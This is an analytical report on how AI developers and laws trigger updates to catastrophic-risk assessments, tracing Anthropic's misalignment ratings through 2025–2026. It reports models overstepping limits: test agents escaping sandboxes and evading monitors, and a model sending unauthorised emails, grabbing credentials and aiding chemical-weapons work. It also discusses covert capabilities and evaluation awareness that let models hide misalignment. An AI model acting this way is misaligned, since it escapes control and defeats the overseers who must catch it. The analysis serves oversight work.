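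This time OpenAI tested its defences by having teams of AI agents try to break out. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's findings that the agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and communicated between tasks meant to be isolated. OpenAI patched the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and resumed training on 1 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company also barred internet access.

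One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. Its developers had fixed the fault in the source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. An organisation that relied on the premise that it ran the latest release of every component would still have had the flaw, even if the premise was true.

The successful escapes are good evidence that the testing was demanding. The Tribune quotes OpenAI as concluding only that it found no easy way for agents to get online while hiding their activity from its monitors. Routes that are difficult to exploit or that the monitors would detect may still exist, so a bound based on these tests would also need evidence that the monitors work and that staff can respond in time.

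Some of that evidence is still uncertain. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system. One would have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had since patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that neither organisation had verified the fixes.

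## What company policies and laws say about updating an assessment

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published policies that commit them to reassessing their models in certain circumstances, and the European Union, California and New York have added their own rules. Most of these duties begin when a developer releases a new model. They are harder to apply when the model stays the same but its tools or users change, as happened with Codex 18 days after its launch.

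### Anthropic's reporting schedule

Anthropic rewrote its voluntary policy on catastrophic risk in February 2026 and had revised it four more times by July. Under version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Each report covers the company's "models and actions" as of a coverage date, which can be up to 30 days before publication. The report may mention later events, but Anthropic doesn't promise to cover them completely.

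Anthropic introduced the coverage date in July so that staff would not have to work very recent changes into a report at short notice. This should make the reports more thorough, but readers wait longer for some information. If Anthropic changed a safeguard the day after a report's coverage date and published the next report six months after that one, readers might not learn of the change for about seven months.

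Every model that is publicly available on the coverage date is in scope. A model that only Anthropic's staff use is in scope if Anthropic has determined, by the time of publication, that it could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those in earlier reports. Any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research is automatically in scope. For in-scope models that it began using internally between reports, Anthropic must later explain how it decided to do so and whether that decision still looks reasonable.

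Anthropic must publish an analysis sooner in two cases. The first is when it publicly releases a model "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed publicly. The second is a finding that an internal model's risks significantly exceed those it has analysed publicly, in which case it has 30 days to publish. The 30 days start at the finding, not when internal use begins, so a slow evaluation delays the deadline.

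Anthropic does not need to write a separate analysis if a system card already includes one, although it says it aims for its risk reports to be more thorough than its system cards. It can also analyse similar models together if it justifies the grouping.

Anthropic has more freedom to change safeguards. It can keep to the practices that a risk report describes, or it can record the changes and disclose them, generally in the next report. It should make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase risk. A bound that assumes one of those safeguards is in place could therefore no longer be justified months before an outside reader finds out.

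### Who checks Anthropic's reports

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each report. They then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The board and the Trust must also approve a decision to proceed if it depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks.

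Anthropic's policy requires a full external review only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits so much that readers could not meaningfully judge its conclusions. The reviewers then receive a nearly complete version, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. The Trust can also request a review at other times. About once a year, another outside party checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its risk assessments were right. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the AI governance research group GovAI welcomes the reports but notes that they still depend largely on self-reporting.

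It is unclear whether the condition for compulsory review now applies. A model is "highly capable" if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the policy's threshold for automated AI research. One way to meet that threshold is for Anthropic to observe or expect a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due to automation. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a securities filing of 10 November in which Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had stated with some uncertainty in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold.

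As Zinner points out, both statements can be true. But the threshold can depend on the pace of progress across the whole company, whereas the rule on external review depends on a particular model. The policy doesn't settle whether the rule applies only once Anthropic names a model that has crossed the threshold, or whether it also covers the models that are producing the faster progress.

Anthropic has sought outside review. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is based on a private version of the August report and other non-public data. Anthropic could redact the review, but METR could disclose any redactions and whether they mattered to its findings. The review appeared on 5 November and assesses Anthropic's models as of 15 July, so even a well-informed outside review can come out almost four months after the date it covers.

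Anthropic has also changed the threshold. It clarified in April that it meant a doubling in the rate of AI progress, not in researchers' productivity. In July it added that the threshold is not met if AI is speeding up research dramatically but overall progress is steady or slowing. For example, AI tools might double the pace of research while other causes halve it. Any record that a model is below the threshold therefore needs to include the policy version. In early November, Anthropic was considering another update, to preserve human control over the development of its most advanced models, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*.

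### OpenAI's framework and its unfinished revision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (updated April 2025) defines the High and Critical levels that OpenAI assigned to its Codex and Astra models. It covers three capability areas, including biology and chemistry. The framework applies to new frontier models and to significant changes in how OpenAI deploys an existing model that make an earlier report on its capabilities or safeguards "no longer reasonably applicable". Until then, OpenAI can keep using the earlier report. The framework sets no deadline in days because the assessment is supposed to come before the deployment.

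OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews these reports and judges how much risk remains. OpenAI's leadership makes the decision, and a board committee oversees the process.

A dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows that the conditions for requiring safeguards can be hard to interpret. According to Fortune (2026), safety experts claimed in February that OpenAI had failed to add required safeguards against misalignment when the model reached High capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were required only if High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which it said the model had not demonstrated. The models behind the Hugging Face attack reportedly worked independently for days, so it would be harder to defend them the same way. An organisation that writes a rule with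 two conditions needs a test for each, because otherwise it can avoid the rule by never measuring the second.

After the attack, OpenAI announced on 18 August that it would revise the framework to better reflect future models and the environments they operate in. On 1 September it still used the existing framework to classify Astra as Critical. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI was still working on a framework that would require this.

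OpenAI's practice has changed faster than its policy. *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes three stages: research, use by OpenAI's own staff, and external release. A model needs a safety review to move to the next stage, and at each stage OpenAI considers whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's "capabilities and access". Considering access is an improvement for anyone trying to keep a risk bound current. But the post sets no trigger for a review when something changes within a stage, such as when a model that is already public gets a new tool. It also states only that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions.

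OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is a separate document that applies relevant parts of the company's approach to legal requirements in California and the EU. When publishing it in May, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of that approach. The document covers models that OpenAI has released externally and some internal models that might circumvent oversight.

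### Google DeepMind's framework

Google DeepMind defines critical capability levels at which a model could pose a severe risk without further safeguards. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it commits to assessing a frontier model before the first external release. It assesses later versions if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. It sets the tests' alert thresholds low enough to give a warning before the model reaches a critical level. Internal governance bodies decide whether the safeguards are adequate.

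DeepMind can therefore reuse an assessment for a later version that is not materially more capable. This rule, like Anthropic's rule for public releases, concerns the model's abilities more than the conditions it operates in.

### The European Union's Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter has the most detailed update rules of these instruments. A developer that signs sends the European Commission's AI Office a model report explaining why a model's risks are acceptable. The developer must update the report when it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that this explanation has been "materially undermined".

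The code gives examples of changes that may require an update. The model's abilities may have changed materially through further training, more computing power at the time of use, or access to additional tools. People may be using the model differently or may have integrated it into different systems. A serious incident or near miss may have occurred, involving either this model or a similar one. New research may have cast doubt on the original tests. The developer must also list in the report foreseeable conditions under which its explanation would no longer hold, and an update may be due if one of them occurs.

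If the developer makes the change deliberately, it must complete the new assessment before offering the changed model on the market. Otherwise, it has a "reasonable" time to complete it after learning of the problem, which leaves room for disagreement.

A developer must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, unless a model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances (which include the tools and access that let it act) have not changed, a more capable model will replace it within a month, or it counts as "similarly safe or safer". Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* describes OpenAI's version of this commitment as a duty to reassess at least every six months whether its reports need updating.

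To use the "similarly safe or safer" exception, the developer compares the new model with a reference model that it knows well and has no reasonable grounds to consider unacceptably risky. The developer must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm. The new model must score no more than negligibly higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, and it must have no known difference in design, affordances or safeguards that could be expected to increase the risk.

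The comparison is a sensible way to avoid repeating work, but it works only if the benchmarks can show a difference between the models. If both get full marks on a test, the developer needs a harder one before it can rely on the old assessment.

### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, has been in force since January 2026 and requires a large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and review it at least once a year. If the developer materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It must also publish a report, including a summary of its risk assessments, before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one.

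The law does not define "substantially modified", but the developer must explain in its framework how it decides whether a modification is large enough to require a new report. The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

SB 53 does not require an independent auditor to check the assessments. Developers must disclose how much they used outside evaluators, but they don't have to use any. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including when a developer fails to follow its own framework.

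New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators amended it in 2026 to follow California's law closely, with a similar trigger for new and substantially modified models. It also creates an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services. Illinois's SB 315 may have triggers and deadlines that differ from California's, so developers with users in Illinois need to check it separately.

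| Instrument | What triggers an update | How fast | What may carry over | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | The calendar; a significantly more capable public model; a significantly riskier internal one | Every 3–6 months; at release; within 30 days of the finding | Earlier public analyses; joint analysis of similar models | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; outside reviewers in some cases |
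| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | A new frontier model; a significant change in deployment | Before deployment | Reports that still reasonably apply | Safety Advisory Group, leadership and a board committee |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (2025) | A new model; a later version with materially greater abilities | Before the first external release; no fixed number of days for later versions | Assessment of a version with similar abilities | Internal governance bodies |
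| EU Code of Practice | Reasonable grounds to think the safety argument is materially undermined; the calendar | Before a deliberate change reaches the market; otherwise in a reasonable time; every 6 months for top models | Evidence from a similarly safe reference model | AI Office; outside evaluators in some cases |
| California's SB 53 | A new or substantially modified model; the calendar for internal use and the framework | By release; every 3 months or another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses; yearly | The existing report, if the model is not substantially modified | Attorney general |
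| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | A new or substantially modified model | By release | As in California | Attorney general and a new state office |

### Calendar and event triggers

A calendar trigger limits how long an assessment can go without review, even if nobody has noticed a reason to review it. The delay can still be long for an AI system. Suppose Anthropic published a report every six months, each report covered changes up to one month before publication, and changes were equally likely on any day. A change would take four months on average to appear in a report, and at most seven. With a report every three months, the average would be two and a half months and the maximum four. At the hypothetical company's rate of 100,000 tasks a year, its agent would complete about 58,000 tasks in seven months.

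Shorter intervals have drawbacks, as Anthropic found early on. Its first policy required evaluations every three months, and Anthropic (2026) records on its policy page that it finished one set three days late because its teams were improving their methods. It found that the schedule led staff to put testing often ahead of testing well. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval to six months of accumulated improvements after training, or a fourfold increase in effective compute, whichever came first. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms.

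The fourfold rule was a numerical trigger, so two people with the same data should usually have agreed on whether it had been reached. The current policy's test, "significantly more capable", leaves more room for disagreement. But the fourfold rule missed changes that use no training compute, such as giving a model internet access. Someone applying the current test can take such changes into account if they remember to consider them.

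Event triggers can be much faster than scheduled reviews, and a trigger that applies before release prevents users from getting a new system while the developer has only the old assessment. But event triggers fail when nobody recognises the event, as happened with Anthropic's missing biological classifiers. Scheduled reporting did not help in that case either, because the February report came out while the classifiers were still missing. A scheduled review can find an unnoticed change only if reviewers recheck the premises instead of updating the previous text.

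The EU code combines both kinds of trigger, but its six-month rule does not require a scheduled update if the model and its affordances have stayed the same, even if attackers have spent those six months learning how to manipulate the model. An update then depends on the developer noticing the attackers' progress and recognising that it undermines the report. The US Department of Energy's ten-year reviews have no such exception, but ten years is far too long to wait between reviews of an AI deployment.

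### A new tool and new users for an unchanged model

Suppose a developer has released a model that cannot run programs, and only to a few hundred vetted companies. The developer's risk assessment relies on both limits. The developer then adds a tool that lets the model run code with internet access, and opens the service to anyone with a credit card. The model's weights have not changed.

| Instrument | New tool | New class of users |
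|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Next scheduled report; unclear whether sooner | Next scheduled report |
| OpenAI's framework | New assessment if the old reports no longer reasonably apply | The same |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Unclear | Probably no new assessment |
| EU Code of Practice | New assessment before release, if the effect is material | The same |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Unclear | Probably no new report |

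The EU code is the clearest on this. Its examples include additional tools and changes in use, and the developer is making the change deliberately, so the developer has to finish the assessment before making it. The developer could still argue that the effect was not material, but that would be difficult if it had listed internet access or unvetted users in its own report as a condition that would undermine the report's conclusion.

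OpenAI's framework should lead to the same result, because a safeguards report that assumed vetted customers and no code execution would hardly be "reasonably applicable" to the new service. But OpenAI itself decides whether a report is applicable, and its staff could reasonably disagree in a less extreme case, such as an extra tool for existing customers.

Under Anthropic's policy, the next risk report would have to cover the new arrangement. The company must analyse it sooner only if it has publicly deployed a model that is "significantly more capable" than all those it has analysed. The policy could be read as counting a model with a code tool as more capable than the same model without one, or as treating them as the same model, which Anthropic has already analysed. The new users make no difference on either reading, because they change who can misuse the model, not what it can do.

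The answer would be different if Anthropic gave the tool to a model that only its staff used. The trigger for such internal models depends on the risks a model could pose, and a tool can increase those risks even if nobody considers the model more capable. The comparison is still with models, but the wording leaves more room to count a change in access. Anthropic could easily word the rule for public models the same way.

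DeepMind's test of "meaningful new capabilities" could cover the tool if the company judges the model and its tools together. It seems less likely to cover new users. The same problem arises under SB 53 and the RAISE Act. A developer might count a model with code execution as a substantially modified version, or it might reserve that phrase for changes to the weights. To learn which reading a company uses in California, one has to check its published framework.

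The developer can remove much of this uncertainty itself. The law requires it to follow its California framework, so if the framework counts new tools with network access and new classes of users as substantial modifications, the developer has to publish a report when it adds them. It could also comply with a narrower definition, which would leave the old assessment in place for a service with a new tool and thousands of unvetted users.

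## How published AI risk ratings were revised in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic's risk reports rate catastrophic risks in words such as "very low" and "low", without probabilities. Its ratings of misalignment risk, the danger that a model acts on harmful aims nobody gave it, began in October 2025 and are the longest public series of this kind. The models, their uses and the evidence have all changed since then, so the series is a good test of a qualitative bound.

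| Published | Models mainly assessed | Rating of misalignment risk |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Very low, but not completely negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low, but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2, an internal model | Low |

### From "very low" to "low"

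Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote the first assessment, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice, when no model had reached the capability level at which Anthropic's policy would require a full argument about misalignment. They assessed the risk of sabotage, in which a model acts on its own and contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. They were moderately confident that Claude Opus 4 had no consistent dangerous goals and that it could not reliably carry out complex sabotage without detection. They did not think this was enough, so they also examined the most likely routes to sabotage one at a time.

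Bowman and colleagues chose the title "risk report" because they were describing the risk as they saw it, without arguing that it was below a preset level. Their rating therefore had no threshold, so nobody could calculate a margin.

According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic also applied the rating to future models within a stated scope. With such a scope, a developer can release a slightly different model without a new analysis, and outsiders can tell when the old rating no longer applies. METR and an internal review team both endorsed the rating but had doubts about some of the arguments and evidence.

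Anthropic published a separate report on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. It had promised one for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, to avoid relying on "difficult and subjective assessments" of whether a model had reached its threshold for automating AI research. This is a bounding step because Anthropic did the work required for a model above the threshold without first deciding whether Opus 4.6 was above it.

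There was also new evidence of misbehaviour in the report, and NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes several examples. Opus 4.6 had occasionally sent emails without permission to finish a task, and in internal use it had aggressively acquired login credentials. In some tests where it operated a computer, it had knowingly given small amounts of help towards chemical weapons. Anthropic kept the rating at "very low" and attributed the limited misalignment to the model trying to complete its task by any means, which prompting could correct. This explanation is a fair reason to doubt that the model had a hidden plan, but it is less reassuring about harm, because a model that ignores limits to finish a task can still break into a real company, as Claude models did in the evaluation incidents.

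METR (2026) reviewed the report as it stood on 11 February and again in a version it received on 3 March. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the March version and finds that Anthropic generally represented the evidence clearly but could have added more analysis in places. Anyone relying on this rating should check which version of the argument they have read.

Anthropic changed the wording of its risk rating for its next model, Mythos Preview. The model could find many severe software flaws on its own, and Anthropic at first offered it only to a limited set of partners. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), dated 7 April, examined the model's opaque reasoning, its ability to keep secrets, and its capacity for careful and decisive action, all of which could help a model hide sabotage. Anthropic concluded that the risk was "very low, but higher than for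 previous models". It also said it would need to make faster progress on mitigations to keep risks low, and that it saw an achievable way to reduce the failures it had found.

In May, Anthropic could reuse part of this work because its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concluded that the model did not advance the capability frontier beyond the company's most capable model. Anthropic still assessed Opus 4.8 for misalignment, which makes sense because a less capable model can behave worse.

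The August report raised the rating to "low". SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models. Model 2, which Anthropic does not plan to release, was a smaller advance than Mythos Preview, although staff used it heavily to write software and generate training data. The main change was therefore in the evidence about how models behave. Anthropic thought the evidence could still plausibly support "very low", but it chose the higher rating. OpenAI had made a similar choice when it treated a Codex model as High because it could not rule that level out.

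### How the August report divides the risk

Anthropic set out its argument about misalignment as eight numbered claims. It first identified eight ways a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe, including underperforming in safety research, planting flaws that a future model could exploit, escaping the company's control, and interfering with government decisions. Claim 7 is that these eight pathways are sufficient, and Claim 8 is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low.

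The remaining risk comes from misalignment that arises unintentionally and causes harm through one of the eight pathways. Anthropic distinguishes known misalignment, of which it has seen examples, from severe misalignment that it has not detected. The undetected kind may be pervasive, appearing across a wide range of inputs, or context-dependent, appearing only with particular ones. For each kind, the risk is roughly

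expected harm = (chance that the misalignment exists) × (harm to expect if it does) × (chance that safeguards fail to stop the harm).

| Kind of misalignment | Does it exist? | Expected harm before safeguards | Would safeguards stop the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Yes | Low (Claim 2) | Likely (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely (Claim 3) | No separate claim | Somewhat likely (Claim 6) |
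| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | No separate claim | Low (Claim 4) | Likely (Claim 5) |

Known misalignment certainly exists, so the argument that its risk is low depends on the misalignment being mild and on the safeguards. For pervasive misalignment, Anthropic puts no upper bound on the harm it could cause and has only modest confidence in the safeguards, so the argument depends almost entirely on Claim 3, that such misalignment is very unlikely to exist.

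Anthropic supports Claim 3 with four kinds of evidence. It says that experience with earlier models and its alignment assessment, which tests for misaligned behaviour, each make pervasive misalignment "unlikely". It says that experiments in which it deliberately trained models to misbehave and an examination of the training process each make it "somewhat unlikely". Its overall verdict of "very unlikely" is stronger than any of these. Several weak pieces of evidence can together support a stronger conclusion, but only if they would not all be wrong for the same reason.

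Claim 1, on which many of the other claims depend, is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight that Anthropic uses to evaluate them and limit harm. A model that could do this might behave well in every test and show nothing unusual during training. The four lines of evidence for Claim 3 all assume to some degree that serious misalignment would be visible.

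### How one doubt affects several factors

A hypothetical calculation shows how much can depend on Claim 1. Suppose an analyst starts with a 5 per cent chance that a model has severe, pervasive misalignment. Four independent lines of evidence show no sign of it, and each divides the odds by three, so together they divide them by 81. But a misaligned model that could hide its aims would pass all four. Safeguards would fail 90 per cent of the time against such a model, and 10 per cent of the time against a misaligned model that could not hide its aims.

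| | 1 per cent chance that a misaligned model could hide | 10 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|
| Factor by which the evidence cuts the odds | 45 | 9 |
| Remaining chance that the misalignment exists | 0.12 per cent | 0.58 per cent |
| Chance that safeguards fail if it does | 46 per cent | 82 per cent |
| Chance that it exists and safeguards fail | 0.05 per cent | 0.48 per cent |

Even a 1 per cent chance that a misaligned model hides successfully nearly halves the strength of the evidence. When that chance rises to 10 per cent, the total risk rises ninefold. Misalignment is then more likely to exist, and the safeguards are less reliable because a misaligned model that has passed every test can probably hide.

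The same doubt affects known and context-dependent misalignment. To support Claim 5, Anthropic argues that, for most kinds of harm, a model trying to cause it would probably try more than once, and that Anthropic would detect at least one attempt. If monitors have an independent 50 per cent chance of catching each attempt, the chance that five attempts all go unnoticed is about 3 per cent. If whatever hides the first attempt also hides the others, that chance is 50 per cent.

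The first limitation Anthropic lists for its misalignment argument is that models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. Another is evaluation awareness. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports Anthropic's view that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers think, which would make good behaviour in those tests weaker evidence of alignment. Models may also know more than researchers think about how staff oversee them, which would reduce confidence that they cannot exploit gaps in that oversight. An analyst who finds evidence of any of these abilities should therefore revisit Claims 2 to 6 together.

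Anthropic says that it is working on more realistic tests but that its measures of evaluation awareness are imperfect. It also became less confident in the evidence from deliberately misaligned models after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Neither point shows that Claim 1 is false.

### A correction to the biological and chemical rating

Anthropic assesses novel weapons separately from "non-novel" ones, which somebody already knows how to make. Its February rating for non-novel weapons assumed that classifiers were screening its models' conversations, but for eleven months the classifiers did not run on its human feedback platforms. Anthropic revised the assessment, in what the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes as a "quiet retroactive downgrade", to a higher level of risk, though no higher than "low".

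Unlike the change in the misalignment rating, the retroactive change corrected Anthropic's view of a risk that already existed in February. Anthropic had closed the gap by August, so the risk through this route had probably fallen. A reader who compared only the two published ratings would see an increase and might conclude that the models had become more dangerous. A rating history could avoid this confusion by recording both what Anthropic believed in February and what it now thinks it should have believed.

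thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* credits Anthropic with disclosing alarming information that it did not have to publish, on the presumption that it is not silently leaving out the worst. The disclosure helps outsiders judge the earlier rating, but they could not have found the error themselves from the February report.

### Automated research when the tests have saturated

Anthropic's February report also assessed the risk of catastrophe from models that automate research and development. By then, Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most tests of its ability to work on its own. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that Anthropic instead relied mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff.

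On 8 May, METR (2026) said that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low. It objected to the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's other main objection was that the argument left out the danger of AI greatly speeding up research before it could fully automate it.

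If all 16 people had answered no, the 95 per cent upper bound on the share of similar staff who would say yes would still be 17 per cent. With one answer missing and the other 15 all no, it would be 18 per cent. The counting mistake would therefore have made little difference to the bound, although it is a reason to check the rest of the work. Staff opinions are only indirect evidence of what a model can do, which is a larger problem and one that a bigger survey would not fix.

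METR agreed with the conclusion but wrote that it would likely have disagreed based only on the evidence in the original report. It was persuaded by evidence that had appeared since the release of Opus 4.6, including its own evaluations. There were also no public reports of the model automating research in any key domain. So the risk was probably very low in February, although Anthropic had not shown that it was.

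If the rating's support now comes from METR's tests and public experience with Opus 4.6, the rating cannot simply carry over to a more capable model. One such model, Mythos Preview, was already a month old when METR's review appeared. Public experience also accumulates only after release, so it cannot support a decision to release a model, and it provides almost no evidence about a model that stays inside the company, such as Model 2.

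In August, the tests were still saturated. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes the rating as staying at "low", but with noticeably less conviction. METR had described the February conclusion as "very low". The two descriptions may refer to different wordings or versions, since METR expected Anthropic to update the public text after its review. The words alone therefore don't show whether the rating changed.

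When the evidence behind a risk rating weakens, a best estimate can stay the same, but an upper bound should normally rise. Suppose an analyst's best estimate of a risk is 1 in 1,000 and the upper limit is 1 in 500. If the tests behind these figures saturate, the best estimate might stay the same while the upper limit rises to 1 in 100. Anthropic kept the same word for its rating and added a caveat, treating the rating more like a best estimate than a bound.

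### METR's reviews of the August report

METR published two reviews of the August report, with very different levels of access. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, dated 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their review "relatively lightweight". They used only the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of their review, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions during Anthropic's review.

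thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, sums up METR's position as questioning the method but affirming that the risk is low. That is useful support for the rating, because an experienced reviewer who found the argument wanting still did not think the risk was higher. But a reviewer who sees only the developer's own report can find faulty reasoning more easily than missing evidence. An independent check of Claim 1 would need access to the models and to records of how they behaved.

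METR had much more access for its review of the automated-research section, published on 5 November. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, a doubling in the pace of AI progress.

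These findings are compatible because the rating and the threshold measure different things. The threshold concerns the speed of progress and is supposed to give a warning before the risk becomes high. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic plans to make its models harder to steal and to monitor all of its own AI development by the time it reaches the threshold. If Anthropic recognised the crossing a few months late, these protections could be late too, even if the "low" rating was right.

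The disagreement was over a small difference in the numbers. In the public report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered a higher factor plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

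Anthropic's reason for this wording was that it thought its central estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But readers of the public version could not tell whether the speed-up was 1.2 or 1.97. Anthropic could reasonably have waited for the next scheduled report if it was 1.2, but at 1.97 the threshold would have counted as crossed under a bounding analysis, because even a small allowance for error would put the upper limit above two.

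Later evidence supported the same conclusion but did not settle the question. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's estimate that benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall range for the speed-up was about 1.3 to 3. These October estimates included newer models than those in the August report, so they are only indirect evidence about 15 July. Five days after METR's review, Anthropic announced in its securities filing that it had met the threshold.

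Outsiders cannot verify much of the evidence behind these revisions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but it acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

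ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. Mother Jones reports criticism that METR depends on Anthropic's cooperation, which could limit METR's ability to act as a check. METR's finding about the threshold was less favourable than Anthropic's public position, which is some evidence of independence, but it doesn't show what METR would have found if Anthropic had been unable to refuse it access.

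### What a verbal rating can absorb or hide

A developer can quickly revise a verbal rating in response to evidence that nobody knows how to put into a formula. Anthropic found the first three evaluation incidents by 24 July and published the higher misalignment rating three weeks later. A numerical bound would have required an estimate of how much a break-in during a test raises the chance of a later catastrophe, and any figure would have been largely invented. The NRC had good models of earthquake risk, and its numerical reassessment still took five years.

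Ratings given in words also avoid false precision. A figure of 1.97 looks exact, but it came from one indicator, and METR's range for the overall speed-up was much wider. "Low, with less confidence than last time" may describe an analyst's knowledge more accurately than a probability with two decimal places.

The disadvantage of verbal ratings is that a risk can change greatly while its rating stays the same. Suppose "very low" covers annual probabilities from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, and "low" begins above that. A risk could rise 45-fold, from 2 in 100,000 to 9 in 10,000, and remain "very low". A further rise of 22 per cent, to 11 in 10,000, would change the rating to "low", and newspapers would report only this smaller rise.

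The April wording, "higher than for previous models", partly solves this by giving the direction of a change, but not its size. Several such comparisons cannot be added up. The hypothetical company could describe each of its six small changes as leaving the risk of file corruption "very low, but slightly higher". Nobody could tell from these descriptions that the sixth change had used up the margin.

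Figures in other Anthropic documents changed while the August rating stayed the same. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi traces estimates of the speed-up over about six weeks, from at least 1.5 in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 to about 1.7 in a card for a Haiku model and 1.9 in METR's report. The figures may not all measure the same thing, and METR's includes internal models that the public had not seen, so part of the increase could be due to better data. Readers who saw only the rating would not have known about the increase.

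A developer could keep its rating in words and add a rough range, such as "between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000", or at least state whether the risk had grown by less than a factor of two or more than a factor of ten. It has less reason to publish only a word for a quantity it already measures, such as the pace of research. It could give the estimate and its range even if it had to withhold the underlying data.

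### Evidence that arrives after the coverage date

Each rating describes risk as of a date before the report was published. Anthropic (2025) based the risk assessment in its pilot report largely on evidence up to 20 August, when it sent a full draft to reviewers. It later clarified the text but did not try to bring it up to date. The August 2026 report and METR's reviews of it had a coverage date of 15 July.

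| Document | Evidence or models up to | Published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot report | 20 August 2025 | 28 October 2025 | 69 days |
| August 2026 report | 15 July 2026 | 14 August 2026 | 30 days |
| METR's review of the misalignment section | 15 July 2026 | 20 October 2026 | 97 days |
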